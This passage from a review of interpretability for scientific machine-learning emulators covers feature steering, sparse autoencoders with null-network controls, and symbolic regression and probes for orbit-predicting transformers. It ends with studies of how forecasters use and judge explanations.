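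The shift is exact only if both features oscillate with the same amplitude. If c ranges from −2 to 2 and s from −1 to 1, the pair moves from (2, 0) to (0, 1) in a quarter-cycle, but a 90° rotation moves it to (0, 2). The pair traces an ellipse in the plot by Hu and colleagues, so their rotation probably distorts the oscillation somewhat as well as shifting it.

They applied the same rotation to sparse features, to principal components and to the raw hidden states. They also tried three simpler changes to single features.

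| Change | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the wake |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, sparse features | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| Rotation, principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Rotation, raw hidden states | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scaling features | −118.6% (error more than doubled) | −81.4% |
| Clamping features | −494.1% (error rose almost sixfold) | −149.6% |

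Hu and colleagues attribute the sparse features' advantage to the way they separate vortex shedding from the rest of the flow. They chose the number of pairs and one other setting on the same run they used for scoring, but this hardly affects the ranking, since even the worst setting for sparse features gave 21.3%. A more serious concern is that 1,024 features offer about 64 times as many possible pairs as 128 components. Some of the advantage may come from having more pairs to choose from, and repeating the test with a dictionary of 1,024 random directions would show how much.

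The scaling result is also puzzling. The researchers optimised the scaling factors, and a factor of 1 would have left the error unchanged, so a successful search should not have doubled it. Scaling alone cannot shift a cosine in time, but the figure of −118.6% probably also reflects a failed optimisation.

### A target made from the emulator's own output

The target in this experiment was the emulator's own prediction, shifted by eight frames. Running the emulator for eight more steps and relabelling the frames would have reproduced it exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the chosen features control the timing of the shedding to some extent, but not whether the method can correct a real error, in which the delay builds up gradually alongside other faults.

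Even for this target, the correction was partial. It reduced squared error by 26.1%, which means typical error fell by 14%, from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the size of the target signal. That is only slightly better than predicting zero everywhere, which would score 1.

Samanta and Behera measured timing errors against the simulation. They estimated the drift during a short calibration period and shifted later predictions to compensate, which removed 41–71% of the error on average, depending on the flow. For perfectly regular shedding, repeating the last cycle worked just as well. When the incoming flow slowly changed speed, repeating the last cycle failed badly, while their correction still removed about half of the error. Their emulator describes the whole flow with only four or eight numbers, so these figures are not comparable with those for MeshGraphNets. But because they corrected the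 timing without knowing what any hidden feature represents, any feature-based method should have to outperform such a correction.

### Adding vortices to a general-purpose model

Walrus is a much larger emulator, with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from fluids to plasmas. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in its hidden states that represents vortices. They subtracted the average hidden state for smooth flows from the average for flows with vortices. Subtracting this difference from the hidden states during a rollout removed vortices from a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, and adding it made vortices appear in a smooth flow.

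Adding the difference gives better evidence than subtracting it, because Walrus predicts changes to the current state, and an intervention that suppressed all change would also keep a smooth flow smooth. But the difference has a separate value for each location, so adding it might insert an average picture of a vortex into the output. Fear and colleagues therefore also averaged the difference over space, so that adding it made the same change at every location. Vortices still formed, although they were smaller and required a stronger intervention. The averaged direction also increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases and produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction with no moving fluid.

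The researchers judged these results mostly from images and did not establish whether the altered flows obey physics. In some cases, a strong intervention visibly distorted the pressure and velocity. By contrast, the altered forecasts of Hurricane Ida had passed approximate checks of the balance between wind and pressure.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, were more sceptical about Walrus. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer and compared each feature's total strength over time with enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in the flow. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, well above the significance threshold of 0.30 that they found by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. But about 10% of all features (roughly 2,000) passed this threshold, which makes the best match less convincing. Maps of the features also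 changed from one time step to the next, even where the flow contained similar vortices.

There are probably many matches because enstrophy declines steadily in this kind of flow. Any feature that also drifts steadily will correlate with it, whatever the feature represents. Shuffling removes the drift, which makes the test too easy to pass.

### Networks that learn from an equation

*PHYSSAE*, by Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), replaces shuffling with a harder comparison. It examines physics-informed neural networks, which are not emulators in the strict sense because they learn from an equation instead of simulation output. One of its examples is the Burgers equation:

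∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x = ν · ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the speed of a fluid along a line. In the second term, the advection term, fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and forms a steep front, or shock. The term on the right is diffusion, which smooths the front. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns u. During training, a program differentiates the network's output, inserts the derivatives into the equation and calculates the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. Training reduces

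loss = 100 · (error at the start) + 100 · (error at the edges) + (mean squared residual)

Patil and colleagues trained 36 small networks, three for each of 12 equations, and a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on each network. They looked for features that tracked physical quantities such as the steepness of the solution. They calculated these quantities from exact or independent numerical solutions. Using the network's own output would have been circular, because the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer.

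They also trained linear probes to recover the individual terms of the equation from the hidden layer. In the Burgers network, the probes had an R² of 0.66 for the diffusion term and 0.45 for the advection term.

### Null networks

To find out how much of this comes from learning the equation, Patil and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on null networks. Five had random weights, and 15 to 18 had learned different equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' results. For both Burgers terms, that percentile was about 0.07, and the trained network's result was far higher.

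The heat equation's solution is a smooth bump that spreads out. The trained network's best features had correlations of about 0.75–0.80 with the bump's height, slope and curvature, but in the same comparison the null networks did at least as well. Even random weights produce many smooth functions of x and t, and some of them resemble any smooth bump. Of the 25 physical quantities in the first six equations, the best feature beat the null networks for 13, and the probe beat them for 16.

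This control answers two objections to matching pictures by eye. The best match among 512 features will be good partly by luck, but each null network has its own dictionary of 512 features, searched the same way. The null networks also produce smooth patterns, unlike shuffled data. Hu and Liu compared their features with random nodes but not with an untrained emulator, so their results cannot show how much of the match with the wake came from training.

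### A test registered in advance

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing equations, quantities and thresholds after seeing the results. Patil and colleagues therefore wrote five predictions and the scoring rules into their code and stored a timestamped record before training networks on three new equations. They chose equations whose fronts form or spread over time, because the slope of a front that only moves can be calculated from its height.

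All five predictions held, and 23 of 24 individual checks passed. One prediction was that the height of the solution would not score clearly above the null networks, because any network can represent it. Testing this prediction could have shown that the method finds structure everywhere.

The table gives the R² for each term. The last column comes from a later check in which the researchers used a cubic formula to predict the terms from only x, t and the network's output.

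| Equation | Term | Trained networks | Null networks (95th percentile) | From output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting state | Advection | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| | Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| | Diffusion | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

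Patil and colleagues conclude that each network represents the terms of the equation it emulates. The diffusion terms are the strongest evidence for this, because the output alone predicts them much less well.

The null networks do not rule out a simpler explanation, that a probe could recover the diffusion term from any network that reproduces this particular front well. The training program calculates the derivatives from outside the network, so the network never has to compute the diffusion term to return u. But to reproduce a steep front, it needs hidden units that switch from low to high near that front. The difference between two units that switch at slightly different places approximates a slope, and combining more of them approximates a curvature, which the probe could use to recover the diffusion term. The probe would fail on networks trained on other equations because their steep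 parts are elsewhere. A network trained directly on the finished solution, without the equation, would distinguish the two explanations.

The predictions also came from the people who developed the method, and Patil and colleagues say an independent replication would be more convincing. Some other predictions they had fixed in advance failed.

### Removing features

To test whether the features affect the solution, the researchers subtracted one feature at a time from the hidden state and ran the rest of the network. They compared each feature with controls that changed the solution by a similar amount overall but did not match the physical quantity. About 48% of the change from removing a matched feature fell within the fifth of the domain where its quantity was largest, compared with 21–26% for the controls.

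This is weaker evidence than the probes provide, because the result partly follows from the method. The researchers selected features that are active where the quantity is large, and removing a feature can only change the hidden state where that feature is active. In the last hidden layer, the change in the solution is exactly proportional to the feature's strength. In earlier layers it need not be proportional, but the correlation between the two was still 0.76–0.91.

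The effect on the residual is more informative, since it measures whether the solution still satisfies the equation. The results were mixed. Removing matched features from the fourth of five layers raised the residual about twice as much as removing control features for the heat equation, and 3.5 times as much for the Schrödinger equation. For several equations the two effects differed little, and for one model of a spreading population, removing the control features raised the residual about ten times more than removing the matched ones.

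The dictionaries were also unstable, as they were for GraphCast. Feature directions from autoencoders trained from different starting weights agreed barely more than random directions. Maps of where the features were active agreed much better, with correlations of 0.81–0.86 between each feature and its closest counterpart. Patil and colleagues therefore interpret only the maps.

### Networks that failed to learn

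The networks failed on two of the 12 equations, with errors of over 90%, and had an error of 30% on a Burgers equation with a very sharp shock. The researchers kept these networks as a further control. If the probes worked equally well on them, the structure would have little to do with solving the equation.

The structure was mostly missing. In the sharp Burgers networks, a probe recovered the steepness of the solution with an R² of 0.54, below the null networks' 0.82. The networks for one of the failed equations, which describes a layer between two phases of a material, scored no higher than the null networks on any probed quantity.

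The other failed equation describes a wave that moves at speed 30. One feature tracked time rather than the wave, though its map would have looked like a success to anyone who compared the pictures by eye. The feature had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. But x only ranges from −1 to 1 while 30t ranges from 0 to 30, so this coordinate depends almost entirely on time. After the researchers removed the influence of time, the correlation was −0.04.

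Patil and colleagues propose the method for diagnosing failed networks. It has limited practical use for this because the probes need the correct solution, and comparing the network's output with that solution would reveal the failure directly. The researchers also tested only small networks and equations in one spatial dimension. Nobody has yet applied the full set of controls to an emulator of a cylinder wake, where the null networks could include MeshGraphNets that are untrained or trained on other flows.

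## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move along ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted where a planet would be, but they did not explain its motion or apply to anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force between any two bodies:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. An emulator of orbits could forecast well by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, or by calculating a force, as Newton did. Scientists know the law completely, so orbits are a good test of whether they can tell which method an emulator uses.

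### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula. The user supplies variables, such as r, and permitted operations, such as addition and division, and a program combines them into candidate formulas. The number of candidates is enormous, since 10 symbols give 10 billion strings of length 10. The program also cannot follow a gradient as network training does, because there are no small steps between a plus sign and a division sign. PySR, a widely used program, instead changes and recombines formulas at random and keeps the best ones.

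A longer formula can nearly always fit the data better, so accuracy alone would favour very long ones. PySR therefore scores each formula by how much it reduces the error per added symbol, compared with the next simpler candidate. The numbers below are made up, and c and d are constants that the program fits.

| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 10 | – |
| c / r | 3 | 6 | 2 |
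| c / (r · r) | 5 | 0.1 | 2.95 |
| c / (r · r) + d · r | 9 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |

The third formula scores best because the fourth's error is only slightly lower, which does not justify four more symbols. A different scoring rule could favor a different formula, so the output is best treated as a short list for a scientist to examine.

### Newton's law from solar-system data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law from the recorded motion of the solar system. Running PySR, their symbolic regression tool, directly on the orbits would have been far too slow, partly because they treated the masses as unknown, so they first trained a graph network and then searched for a formula that described one part of it. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had introduced this approach,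 based on the similarity between messages in a graph network and forces in mechanics.

The data were NASA's positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. For each pair of bodies, a small network computes a vector from their relative position and two adjustable numbers, one for each body. The graph network adds up the vectors for each body and divides the sum by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the weights and the bodies' numbers together, except for the Sun's number, which is fixed at 1 to set the scale.

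This design contains a good deal of Newton's physics:

- Dividing by the body's number is Newton's second law, F = ma, and turns the number into a mass.
- The network computes one vector per pair and gives the second body its exact opposite, which is Newton's third law.
- The forces on a body simply add up.
- Only relative positions enter the calculation, so the location of the solar system in space cannot matter. Random rotations of the training data teach the network that its orientation does not matter either.

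The researchers also supplied distances as logarithms, which turn an inverse-square law into a straight line. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

PySR then searched for a formula that matched the small network's output at 500 points, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Newton's law scored highest of more than 100 million formulas. The estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it affects only the motion of its neighbours.

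The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose forecasts drifted after several months. It is therefore not a fully faithful description of the network. Because PySR selects for short formulas, it left out the network's errors. That is ideal for discovering a law, but the formula can't explain why the network's forecasts drift.

Scientists already knew the answer in this case. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the same framework has also produced a new formula in cosmology that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures.

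### A transformer trained on 10 million sequences

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose network would arrive at Newton's law with none of it built in (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million weights. Each simulated training sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The simulations left out the small forces between planets. To turn positions into tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts, the researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

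The transformer predicted orbits very well. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues decided against training a probe to read the force from the hidden states, a method researchers had used for cyclones in GraphCast, because many different quantities may be readable from the same hidden state, and a probe cannot show which of them the model uses.

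Studies of other networks support this objection. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes found many properties of Sudoku puzzles and mazes in a network that solves them. Removing the directions that the probes had identified affected the network about as little as removing random directions. A successful probe therefore does not guarantee that the network relies on the directions it found, although the network may still use the information if it stores it in several places at once. The review *Understanding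 AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the quantity of interest.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues instead tested how the transformer extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Many functions fit a few data points equally well, and the kind that a learning method tends to choose is its inductive bias. If the transformer has organised orbits according to Newtonian mechanics, it should prefer functions of the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. The test, called an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

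1. Choose the quantities that determine the future under the postulated law. For Newton's law, this state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small data sets. Each uses a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and gives its value at one moment in each of 100 orbits.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each data set, which means continuing its training on the new task.
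4. Use all 100 copies to make predictions for the same new orbits.
5. For each pair of orbits, calculate how similar the predictions are across the copies.
6. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the similarity in step 5 is

I(x₁, x₂) = −mean over D of (m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂))²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D. The similarity is 0 if every copy makes the same prediction for both inputs, and negative otherwise.

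Suppose two sequences end with identical planets at the same position and velocity around identical stars, but one lists positions weekly and the other every half-year. The state is the same even though the tokens are quite different, so the oracle makes the same prediction for both, whatever weighted sum it has learned. A transformer that extrapolates from the state should also make the same prediction for both.

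Unlike the oracle, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The comparison somewhat favored the oracle, which received the planets' masses. The transformer could not work these out from the motion of a light planet around a heavy star. But a transformer still did poorly when Vafa and colleagues trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two values from each test orbit.

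In the board game Othello, networks that scored better on this kind of test also tended to learn new tasks about the board more successfully, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and measure.

### Five formulas for one force

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force vectors on the planets of our solar system. They trained it on the true vectors at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then ran PySR on its predictions for five random samples of 1,000 points each.

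| Sample | Formula found (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁ · m₂ / r² |

When the researchers applied PySR to an oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so PySR did not cause the failure.

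The fine-tuned transformer probably computes one complicated function that no short formula fits, and PySR returns a different bad approximation each time. This seems more likely than Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, because the same network made all the predictions. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance, and before scaling they can only vary between 0.54 and 1. The true force changes almost 20,000-fold between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is roughly the range of orbit sizes in the simulations. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they probably do not describe the network accurately.

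### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the transformer's weights, so a poor result may come from the new training rather than from what the transformer had already learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, after repeating the orbit experiment. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its hidden states. The probe's output followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, even for orbits outside the range of the training data. With methods that adapt the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

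They also examined what had gone wrong and found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers a great deal. These layers lost information about speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and the network came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas above, three of which contain a mass but no distance. Masses in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues vary up to 10,000-fold between planets, so learning a typical force for each system may be the quickest way to reduce the error. This shortcut is much like a climate emulator's use of CO2 to predict land warming.

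Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave good predictions of the energy even for a supernova simulation that several networks had failed to learn, evidently because the network learned the task during the test.

The original objection still applies to the linear probe, though comparing it with a probe on the raw inputs helps a little. In a simulation of turbulence, a linear probe for energy had a correlation of 0.83 on hidden states but only 0.32 on the raw input. The network had therefore made the information easier to read, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

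Vafa and colleagues state that they study how a model learns, not what its hidden states contain. Their test is the relevant one for a scientist who plans to fine-tune an emulator for a new task, because a failure matters to that scientist even if fine-tuning caused it. The test gives, at best, indirect evidence of how the emulator makes its forecasts.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that transformers can get better at forecasting orbits without getting better at predicting the direction of the force. They trained several transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits, and some also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This extra task improved the orbit forecasts in all five pairs of training runs. But when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on 25 known forces per orbit, the predicted force directions scored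 0.29 both with and without the extra task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

How a network is first trained can matter, though. A transformer trained to predict positions relative to the star, with an added objective for how its hidden states change over time, scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain version. Each version was trained only once.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had not learned Newton's law. They identified three obstacles and a remedy for each, and they describe each remedy as adding an inductive bias.

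The first obstacle was the rounding of coordinates into bins. The transformer represents each of the 7,000 bins by a vector that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. It has to learn during training which bins are adjacent. In the published transformer, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances, let alone forces. This somewhat overstates the case, because the transformer's forecasts were very precise, so its later layers must represent positions well in some form.

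In experiments on simple waves, they found that the quality of the map depends on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser. The better solution was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which provides spatial smoothness from the start.

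This created the second obstacle, instability. In a rollout, small errors accumulated until the planet fell into its star or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, the continuous-coordinate network was more accurate than the best binned version at every amount of data they tried. Without noise it could do worse, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

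The third obstacle was the long context, meaning the number of earlier positions that the network receives. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the star's mass is known. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 · r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as a vector and a its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms give the place the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at constant speed, and only the last term involves gravity. A network that receives just two positions must supply that term, whereas a network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue it.

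Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on all of a network's layers to establish which method it had learned, and reported the best result for each quantity. For Newton's method, they probed the strength and components of the force. For Kepler's, they probed the long and short axes of the ellipse and a vector that describes its direction and elongation.

| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
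|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the scores shifted steadily from one pattern to the other. The network that showed the least evidence of Newton's law made the most accurate forecasts. Accuracy rose with context length, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

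The opposite results for the two networks are more convincing than a single successful probe would be, but even the probe scores of 0.9 are hard to interpret. If we solve the equation above for a, the force is approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a probe might recover much of it from any network that stores its recent inputs and its forecast.

The design of the two-position network is better evidence than the probes, because the network never receives the history it would need to fit an ellipse. Researchers could test the 100-position network by giving the planet a sudden push halfway through the input. A network that calculates forces would follow the new orbit straight away, while one that fits an ellipse to all the points would predict something between the old orbit and the new one.

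The remedy also relies on every star having the same mass, as in the data of Liu and colleagues. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the mass varies tenfold. A network cannot work out how strongly a star pulls from two positions alone, so it would need at least a third to predict those orbits accurately.

### Adding a planet that should not matter

Changing the input and observing the forecast avoids the problems with both probes and fine-tuning. Christou and colleagues added a second planet to the input of their transformers. Planets do not attract each other in the simulation that produced the data, so the first planet's true orbit did not change. Yet for the transformer that used relative positions, the error for the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04 squared Earth–Sun distances, which is about the error from assuming that the planet stands still.

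The failure shows that the transformer had not learned a rule that works for any number of bodies, as Newton's does. The graph network of Lemos and colleagues has such a rule built in, because it calculates a force for each pair of bodies and adds the forces up. Christou and colleagues could prevent the failure by running their transformer separately on each planet and its star, but only because they had supplied the rule that the planets do not affect each other. The failure does not show how the transformer forecasts ordinary orbits, because all the training systems had only one planet and a second was an unfamiliar input.

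## How scientists use and judge explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use to a forecaster who has no time to interpret it. Tests on networks cannot show whether people understand an explanation or make better decisions with it. A few researchers have shown explanations to forecasters and other specialists, mostly in small trials that collected their opinions.

### Trials with forecasters and other specialists

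For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with South Korea's weather service. Their network uses an hour of radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. In meetings with the national meteorological institute and outside experts, they found that forecasters wanted to know how well the network performs for each type of rainfall, where in the radar image a developing storm originates, and how reliable the prediction is at each location.

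The researchers answered with charts of past performance, attribution maps and corrected confidence values. The correction reduced the average error in the network's confidence for six-hour forecasts from 32 percentage points to 0.3.

Four forecasters then compared a display with predictions only, one with the three explanations added, and one with simplified explanations and extra weather maps. On five-point scales, they rated their trust in the predictions higher when explanations were included. But they found the attribution maps hard to understand and thought they would probably not use them or the confidence values at work, where they often have to decide quickly. By contrast, the review *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) states that forecasters often rely on measures of input importance.

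Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased "decision utility", but they collected only ratings, not decisions. More trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable, and the trial did not compare trust in correct and incorrect predictions.

The researchers had chosen integrated gradients because the network's performance dropped fastest when they removed the inputs this method ranked highest, so a lack of faithfulness was not obviously the problem. Averaged over 75 cases, the maps also showed something simpler and perhaps more useful, that the network mainly uses radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the network's forecasts may be guesses from about the third hour onwards. A forecaster can remember this limit without reading an attribution map. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology,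 Part I* (2022) cites early evidence that non-technical explanations may affect how much users trust such guidance.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, tested a display that shows several explanations of one model side by side. The model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees), not an emulator. It classified events by whether cloud ice appeared in the ICON weather model, in observations or in both. Two visualisation specialists and one meteorological data expert thought aloud while interpreting the display, then rated it.

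All three agreed that they could identify the inputs behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting the model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert had more trouble than the others relating the attributions to the trees' decision rules. The researchers did not test whether the display reduced excessive trust, for example by including wrong predictions.

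Studies outside the physical sciences have measured whether people find errors. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Forecasters may be affected in the same way.

### When explanations disagree

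In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, a perspective paper in Geoscientific Model Development, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that different methods can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. They cite a study of machine-learning practitioners by Krishna and colleagues, in which 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanations or no idea how to choose. That percentage is based on answers from 14 people.

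Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom (84%) had encountered disagreements between explanations in their work. They expected different methods to rank the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same signs, though they didn't expect the numbers to match. The researchers then turned these expectations into measures. For example, one explanation of a rain forecast might rank humidity, wind and pressure highest, while another ranks wind, humidity and temperature highest. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so the "feature agreement" is 2/3. No input has the same position in both, so the "rank agreement" is 0.

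They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. How much the methods agreed depended strongly on how finely they divided the input. On photographs, KernelSHAP and LIME both scored large patches, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses near one input.) Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their scores had a correlation of 0.001. Weather maps resemble the second case, because they also consist of thousands or millions of small cells.

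Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the data about defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions, so a scientist who knows which she wants can ignore this conflict. But disagreement between methods that measure the same thing is a real problem, as in the North Atlantic map of Bommer and colleagues, where two methods for measuring contributions gave opposite signs.

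The 86% comes from a separate online study of 25 people: 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 12 data scientists and engineers from three companies. Krishna and colleagues do not describe any of them as physical scientists. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven facts about them. At the end, 14 said they also encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work and described how they dealt with them.

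| How they resolve disagreements | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A personal rule, such as a favourite method | 7 | 50% |
| No way of resolving them | 5 | 36% |
| A measure such as faithfulness | 2 | 14% |

The first two rows make up the 86%. Because the sample is so small, the true share among similar practitioners could plausibly be between about 57% and 98%. The finding is a reasonable warning for scientists, but it doesn't measure what they do. Scientists can also settle disagreements using methods these practitioners lacked, such as adjoint models and artificial problems with known answers.

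For about a third of their choices in the five examples, people said they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. This is more worrying for science, because a meteorologist who does the same may well pick an unfaithful map.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanations part of a model's training. This might reduce confusion, but if a model is trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also point out that explanations can agree about a model that is wrong.

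### Understanding a model through its components

O’Loughlin and colleagues think scientists should aim for something that attribution maps cannot provide. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, and component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model causes a success or an error. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

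1. Climate scientists can often trace the behaviour of a physics-based model to one of its components, such as the cloud scheme.
2. This tells them what to repair, and helps them anticipate how the model will behave in other conditions.
3. Methods such as SHAP only relate inputs to outputs, so they cannot identify the responsible component.
4. Neural networks can also have components with known roles.
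5. Researchers should therefore build networks with such components.

Two cases from climate modelling support the opening claim. In 1995, Gleckler and others investigated why several atmospheric models implied that the ocean in the southern hemisphere carried heat north, when it should carry it south towards the pole. They suspected the clouds, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observed values and recalculated the heat transport. The result was southward. More recently, the climate model CESM2 became unstable when scientists used it to simulate the last ice age. Going back to an older scheme for cloud particles restored normal behaviour, and the scientists found incorrect particle concentrations in the newer scheme.

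O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of tracing has limits. The components of a climate model affect each other as it runs, so its overall behaviour is not a simple sum of theirs. Scientists therefore understand these models only partly, and the standard for emulators should not be higher.

Input–output methods cannot identify which component of a network is at fault, but scientists can sometimes repair the network without knowing this. For example, SHAP, an input–output method, revealed that a network in ICON used rain as if it caused convection. Retraining the network without rain as an input made the simulations much more realistic.

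O'Loughlin and colleagues give three examples of networks with understandable components. In the first, Beucler and others added layers that force a convection network to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network was the most accurate in the present climate, but it broke the conservation laws by roughly 20 W/m² there and by more than 500 W/m² in a climate 4 K warmer. The constrained network conserved both almost perfectly and was more accurate than the unconstrained one in the warmer climate. But a network that was only penalised for violations during training also did well in the warmer climate, so the layers make the success easier to explain but are not essential for it.

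Their next example is the weather emulator FourCastNet, which became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced this to a component that represents weather as a sum of waves on a flat, repeating surface, which does not work at the poles. The emulator remained stable for up to a year when they used waves designed for a sphere. The diagnosis is convincing, but it explains only the stability and leaves most of the network unexplained. The new version, SFNO, still had some physically unexplained sensitivities in its forecast of Storm Xynthia.

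The last example weakens the conclusion that scientists need to design the components themselves. Bau and others examined a trained image-generating network and found groups of neurons that produced trees or doors. Switching these neurons off removed the objects from the image. The work on GraphCast's cyclone feature similarly explained a network after it had been trained. Examining an existing network can therefore provide component-level understanding, although a group of neurons or a feature that changes between training runs is harder to rely on than a cloud scheme that programmers wrote for a purpose.

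### Readable models or explanations afterwards

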